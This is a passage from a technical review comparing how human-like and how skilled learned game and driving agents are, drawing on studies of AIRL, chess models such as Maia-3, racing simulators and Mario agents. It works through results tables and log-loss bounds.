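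That task was MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. AIRL's learned reward strongly favoured pushing right, and leaving the engine off was not the best-rewarded action in any state. The hybrid's reward favoured each of the three actions in some part of the task. AIRL's result is similar to the one in the crossing game, where the learned rewards favoured going forward even in situations where people usually stood still.

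These results support the idea that AIRL needs a more direct signal about people's individual decisions. They are weaker evidence about the cloning term itself, because Hybrid-AIRL also adds random noise to the agent's actions before they reach the discriminator. Some versions, though not the one used in poker, also train the learned reward to match the true one. The poker records also leave out folded hands, so the agent couldn't learn when people fold. Silue and colleagues didn't report whether Hybrid-AIRL agreed with the demonstrators more often than cloning alone would have.

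## Whether greater skill costs resemblance

In the crossing game, standard AIRL agents reached the far side more often than the people they learned from, but predicted those people's decisions less well than behavioural clones did. The extra success doesn't necessarily explain the worse prediction. An agent that plays better than people must do something they don't, so some loss of resemblance is unavoidable beyond human skill, but it can be very small. An agent that still plays worse than people may become more like them by improving.

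### What a success rate implies about resemblance

Suppose people succeed in 70% of rounds, and training raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 95%. Up to 70%, the agent can improve by eliminating mistakes that no person would make, such as walking into a stationary car, which also makes it more human-like. Gains beyond 70% require choices that people don't make.

The outcome gap therefore falls from 0.30 to zero, then rises to 0.25. A researcher who measured it only before and after training would conclude that the agent had become slightly more human-like, and would miss that it had gone from performing worse than people to performing better.

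The success rate also sets a lower limit on log-loss, because an agent can't have a different success rate from people without making different decisions somewhere. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, its log-loss on people's decisions, added up over a round, must exceed the lowest achievable total by at least

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{p} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{1-p}$$

which is the KL divergence between people's outcomes and the agent's.

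| Agent's success rate | Outcome gap | Minimum excess log-loss per round (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 55% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a smaller outcome gap than the one that succeeds 40% of the time, but a higher minimum log-loss. Its log-loss is higher because it gives too little probability to failures, which make up 30% of people's rounds.

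The table shows only how human-like an agent could be at each level of skill. An agent that succeeds exactly 70% of the time may still cross the road in a way no person would.

How much resemblance an agent loses by becoming more skilled depends on how many decisions it has to change. Suppose people make 45 decisions per round and fail in 30 of 100 rounds, each time because of one badly timed step. An agent that corrects 25 of those steps and copies everything else would succeed 95% of the time while differing from people on only 25 of 4,500 decisions, or 0.6%. In a motor race, by contrast, the lap time depends on every movement of the pedals, so a faster driver may have to differ from a slower one all the way round the track.

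### Collecting coins in a virtual field

Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues (2022), in *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance*, used reinforcement learning to improve cloned agents that had performed worse than people. Volunteers had eight minutes to collect up to 325 coins in a virtual field 160 metres square. A hundred coins were placed at random and the rest were in four clusters. Each coin appeared only when the player came within 8 metres. The researchers used 50 runs, ten from each of five people who had practised the day before. These people collected 244 coins on average, or 75% of the total.

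The researchers trained a separate clone on each run. In every state, the clone received its position, whether a coin was nearby and the direction of the nearest visible coin, then chose one of eight directions to move in. None of the 50 clones matched human performance. This may be because people can remember which areas they have already emptied, while the clones had no memory.

Each clone then practised for up to 10 million steps with a reward of 1 per coin. Of the 50 agents, 39 then collected more coins than the human average, and 31 beat the score of the human run they had copied. Agents that started from scratch, with the same reward and the same amount of practice, scored far below humans. People collected more than 85% of the coins in five of their 50 runs, but no agent collected that many.

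This experiment shows that training with a task reward can raise a clone's performance to human level and somewhat beyond. It doesn't show whether the gain reduced resemblance, because the researchers evaluated the improved agents by the coins they collected, not by how closely their routes or decisions matched people's. Resemblance may have fallen if the agents learned routes that no participant took, or risen if they stopped making mistakes that only the clones made. Giammarino and colleagues observe that agents trained from a clone explored the field very differently from those trained from scratch, so the further training probably preserved some of what the clones had learned from people.

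### Racing, steering and shooting

Racing gives better evidence that an agent can be skilled without resembling people. Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica (2021), in *Comparing driving behavior of humans and autonomous driving*, asked professional, amateur and novice drivers to set the fastest lap they could on the Barcelona circuit in a professional simulator. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for speed along the track and reducing the reward when it strayed from the fastest person's line. After three days of training, the agent completed a lap in 98.91 seconds, compared with 99.08 for the best human lap.

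To compare driving styles, the researchers summarised each lap with 33 measurements of engine speed and the driver's use of the throttle, brake and steering wheel. A linear model fitted to human laps predicted the times of other human laps with an average error of 3.64 seconds, but it failed completely on the agent's laps. A model fitted to the agent's own laps had an average error of only 0.62 seconds, so the measurements contained enough information to predict its times. Recordings of the controls also showed that the agent braked later than the fastest person, pressed the throttle more abruptly and kept the front tyres at the limit of their grip for more of each corner.

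The agent was therefore slightly faster than people and drove quite differently, but it may not have needed to drive differently to be faster. The best human times for each sector of the track add up to a lap of 97.7 seconds, 1.2 seconds quicker than the agent's best. Nobody achieved all of those times in one lap, and a driver might not be able to, since the fastest way through one sector can spoil the approach to the next. Some of the difference in style probably arose because the agent had no body and could move the controls faster than a person's hands and feet can.

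Reward-trained agents can also behave much like people without any human data. In *Navigational Behavior of Humans and Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rigoli, Patil and colleagues (2021) compared how 192 people and 20 agents steered around obstacles to reach a target. The agents earned 1 point for reaching the target and lost 1 for hitting an obstacle or running out of time. Across 108 combinations of obstacles, start and target, on average 98.45% of the agents' mean path lay within the band containing the middle 95% of people's paths. In 73% of the combinations, people and agents preferred the same route or routes.

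The task probably explains much of this similarity. The researchers told people to reach the target as quickly as possible without hitting anything, which is close to what the agents' reward encouraged. There were also few sensible ways to do it. The band is also a lenient test, because if half the people pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a path straight through the obstacle lies within the band.

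The agents' paths varied much less than people's, with an average distance between two agents' paths less than half that between two people's. People had more than one popular route in 42% of the combinations, compared with 28% for agents. A crowd of these agents would walk in plausible places but would be far too uniform. The study provides little evidence about whether greater skill reduces resemblance to people, because people had to restart any trial in which they hit an obstacle, so every recorded human path was a success.

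In *Behavioural Cloning in VizDoom*, Amadori, Bradley and colleagues used behavioural cloning to train agents to play the shooting game Doom 2 from images of the screen. They report that the clones played about as well as an average player in their data and worse than agents trained with common reinforcement-learning methods, which reach a superhuman level, but behaved much more like humans. The two kinds of agent differ in training method as well as skill, so the clones may seem more human because they copied people rather than because they were less skilled.

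Agents that copy people can pick up habits that don't help them win. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) describes a clone that stops partway through a turn, as a player does when the mouse reaches the edge of its mat, and sometimes shoots at chickens. Training on a reward for winning would not encourage these habits. A fine-tuned version of the clone also takes cover while reloading, as skilled players do, so copying can teach an agent people's skills as well as their quirks.

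### Chess and the successors of Maia

Chess programs have long been much stronger than people, and millions of human games are available for comparison. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson, 2020) introduced the Maia clones, which are based on the chess program AlphaZero. Maia predicted people's moves much better than existing engines, which choose moves to win. The University of Toronto describes it as trading raw power for a more human-like style. When engines are this much stronger than people, greater skill does reduce resemblance, because they keep finding strong moves that most people would miss.

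Maia's successors predict moves better still. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared them on 884,049 positions from fast online games.

| Model | Action match |
|---|---|
| Maia (2020), using the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% |
| Allie (2024), with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% |

Allie, a chess model from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), decides how long to search by predicting how long a person would think. Searching raised the share of its moves that matched human players' moves by only 0.2 percentage points. Even a perfect model would score far below 100% on this measure because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, the same amateur doesn't always play the same move in the same position.

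Monroe and colleagues also used Maia-3's network design in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays to win. The new design raised Leela's strength by more than 100 Elo points, enough to raise the expected score in an even match from 50% to about 64%. The same design therefore helped with both resemblance and strength. The two systems play differently because Maia-3 was trained on human games and Leela on games that an engine had played against itself.

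Some gains in predicting human moves don't come from playing better chess. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that takes account of the players' clocks. On 1.49 million positions, it matched the human move 1.34 percentage points more often than Maia-3, and its lead grew to 4.92 points when players were critically short of time. Shuffling the time information removed 4.3 of those 4.92 points, so most of that lead came from the clock. Maia-3's developers had excluded positions reached after a player's clock fell below 30 seconds, which put Maia-3 at a disadvantage in time trouble, but the new model also led under Maia-3's own test conditions. People play differently when they are about to run out of time, and a model has to reproduce this to resemble them, even where it makes the play worse.

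For the very best players, on the other hand, better chess does improve prediction. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, combined Maia-3 with Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. The procedure has three steps:

1. Maia-3 lists the 16 moves it considers most likely from a human player.
2. Stockfish evaluates each of these moves by searching ahead.
3. A small network, trained on the moves people actually played, uses the evaluations to adjust Maia-3's probabilities.

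In fast games by people rated above 3000, this raised action match from 60.1% to 66.1%. The effect on log-loss depended strongly on the players' rating:

| Players' rating | Reduction in log-loss |
|---|---|
| 2500 to 2800 | 0.5% to 0.6% |
| 2800 to 2900 | 4.3% |
| 2900 to 3000 | 11.9% |
| Above 3000 | 21.9% |

The engine helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely failed because of a tactic and the player avoided that move. Maia-3 calculates less well than these players, so adding calculation makes its predictions more human. This fits the rising part of the curve and the finding by Jacob and colleagues that search helps more when predicting stronger players.

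The sample above 3000 has only 105 players, and cheating could distort it. Carlson removed accounts that the website had labelled as programs or flagged for breaking its rules, which had made up 76% to 98% of the data in this range. If some of the remaining players secretly used engines, Stockfish would predict their moves well because engines had chosen them. Carlson also had no engine evaluations for players below 2500, so the study doesn't test whether the same method would make predictions of weaker players worse.

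### Agents that did well and seemed human

Several methods have improved resemblance with little or no loss of performance. Chess and Go programs given a moderate penalty for departing from human play won more games and predicted people's moves better. HiMAQ, which restricts a robot hand to human-like movements, made the hand far more human-like without reducing its success on three of four tasks.

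Milani and colleagues also made an agent look more human without slowing it down, by penalising unnatural movements. The earlier agents in their navigation game lost 0.01 points per step and 1 point for dying, and gained points for approaching and reaching the goal. This reward didn't discourage unnatural movements, although they didn't make the agents any faster.

Agents in Super Mario Bros. give more mixed evidence. Zhou, Machado and Harteveld (2023), in *Cautious Curiosity*, started from an existing method that rewards an agent for curiosity, meaning that it earns more for reaching situations it predicted badly. Their version does this only up to a threshold $\psi$. With the scaling factor set to 1, a prediction error $e$ earns

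$$r = \begin{cases} e & \text{if } e \leq \psi \\ 2\psi - e & \text{if } e > \psi \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 10, an error of 8 gives a reward of 8, but an error of 14 gives only 6. The agent therefore receives less reward for very unfamiliar situations. It also received a reward for the game itself.

One hundred people rated clips of three average human players and four kinds of agent on a scale from 0 (definitely not human) to 10 (a real person). The raters saw three clips of each. A random agent never finished the level and received median ratings of 3, 4 and 3.

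| Player | Time to finish | Mistakes | Median rating of each clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 s | 3.67 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Cautious curiosity | 65 s | 4 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Game reward only | 60 s | 1.33 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Ordinary curiosity | 58 s | 1 | 5, 6, 4.5 |

Among the three trained agents, the more skilled ones seemed less human. The cautious agent, which was the slowest and made the most errors, received the same median ratings as people. It still finished in about two thirds of the time people took, so being faster than people didn't make it look artificial. Raters most often cited mistakes as the reason for thinking a player was human (59 of 133 explanations), and fast movement or reactions as the reason for thinking it was a machine (127 of 341).

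The result is also narrow. The cautious agent's ratings did not differ significantly from those for people or from those for the agent with only the game reward (p = 0.16 for both). All the clips came from one level. When Zhou and colleagues tried the cautious agent on three others, it died near the start.

In a team game, the agent that won most often against people was also the one they most often called human-like. Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, built a game in which two teams of two fight over a small zone. A team wins by occupying it for a total of eight seconds. The researchers compared three ways to control a team:

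- A large language model, which is a program trained on text, chose one of four skills for each agent about twice a second. The skills were moving to the zone, fighting, defending the zone and retreating to recover health. The researchers had trained each one separately by reinforcement learning.
- A behaviour tree used hand-written rules in a fixed order of priority to decide what each agent should do.
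- A single policy learned the whole game by reinforcement learning.

Fifteen people played against all three, for 90 rounds per type of opponent, and chose the one that seemed most human-like.

| Opponent | Rounds won against people | Chosen as most human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with learned skills | 25.6% | 9 of 15 |
| Behaviour tree | 13.3% | 1 of 15 |
| Single learned policy | 1.1% | 5 of 15 |

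The most successful opponent received the most votes, but skill alone doesn't explain the ranking, since the weakest opponent received five votes and the behaviour tree only one. Players said they noticed when agents adapted to them or went to recover health after taking damage. In matches between agents, the team led by the language model picked up health 0.57 times per round, compared with 0.35 for the behaviour tree and 0.08 for the single policy. Going to recover health is both useful and human-like, so learning to do it can improve an agent's performance and its resemblance to people.

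This is good evidence that better play needn't look less human, but only for agents weaker than people, since human teams won most rounds against every opponent. Even the favourite averaged only 2.8 out of 5 for human-likeness, just below the neutral 3. With so few voters, its lead of nine votes to five over the single policy could easily be chance. It was also not clearly the strongest agent by every measure. In 1,000 rounds between the two, the behaviour tree won 51.5% and the language model's team 46.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

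### What follows for AIRL

An agent can be both less human-like and less skilled than another. In the crossing game, GAIL agents were worse than behavioural clones both at predicting people and at crossing safely. Guo and colleagues describe a reward-trained agent that succeeded only 43% of the time and moved noticeably unlike people. So AIRL's low action match is not evidence that it performs well. Kim and colleagues' highway results don't show whether AIRL drove better or worse than the students.

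In the crossing game, AIRL did perform better than people, with a success rate of 78.9% against their 51.9%. The formula for the minimum log-loss gives a rough estimate of how much resemblance AIRL had to lose to do this. With these two rates, the estimate is 0.18 nats per round, or about 0.004 for each of a typical round's 45 decisions. The AIRL agents' log-loss was 14.7 nats per decision higher than the clones'. The true minimum is probably higher than 0.004, because players differ from one another and an agent can't control the cars, but it is very unlikely to explain more than a small part of the 14.7-nat difference.

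When the clones always took their most probable action, they also succeeded more often than people. Their action match did not drop, because it depends only on the most probable action, but their action rates became less human-like.

AIRL's extra success may therefore come largely from the task reward for crossing safely, and its poor predictions largely from too little reward for varied behaviour. Researchers could test this by training AIRL agents with different amounts of each reward and measuring both success and log-loss. If log-loss fell sharply while success stayed near 79%, most of the lost resemblance would have been avoidable.
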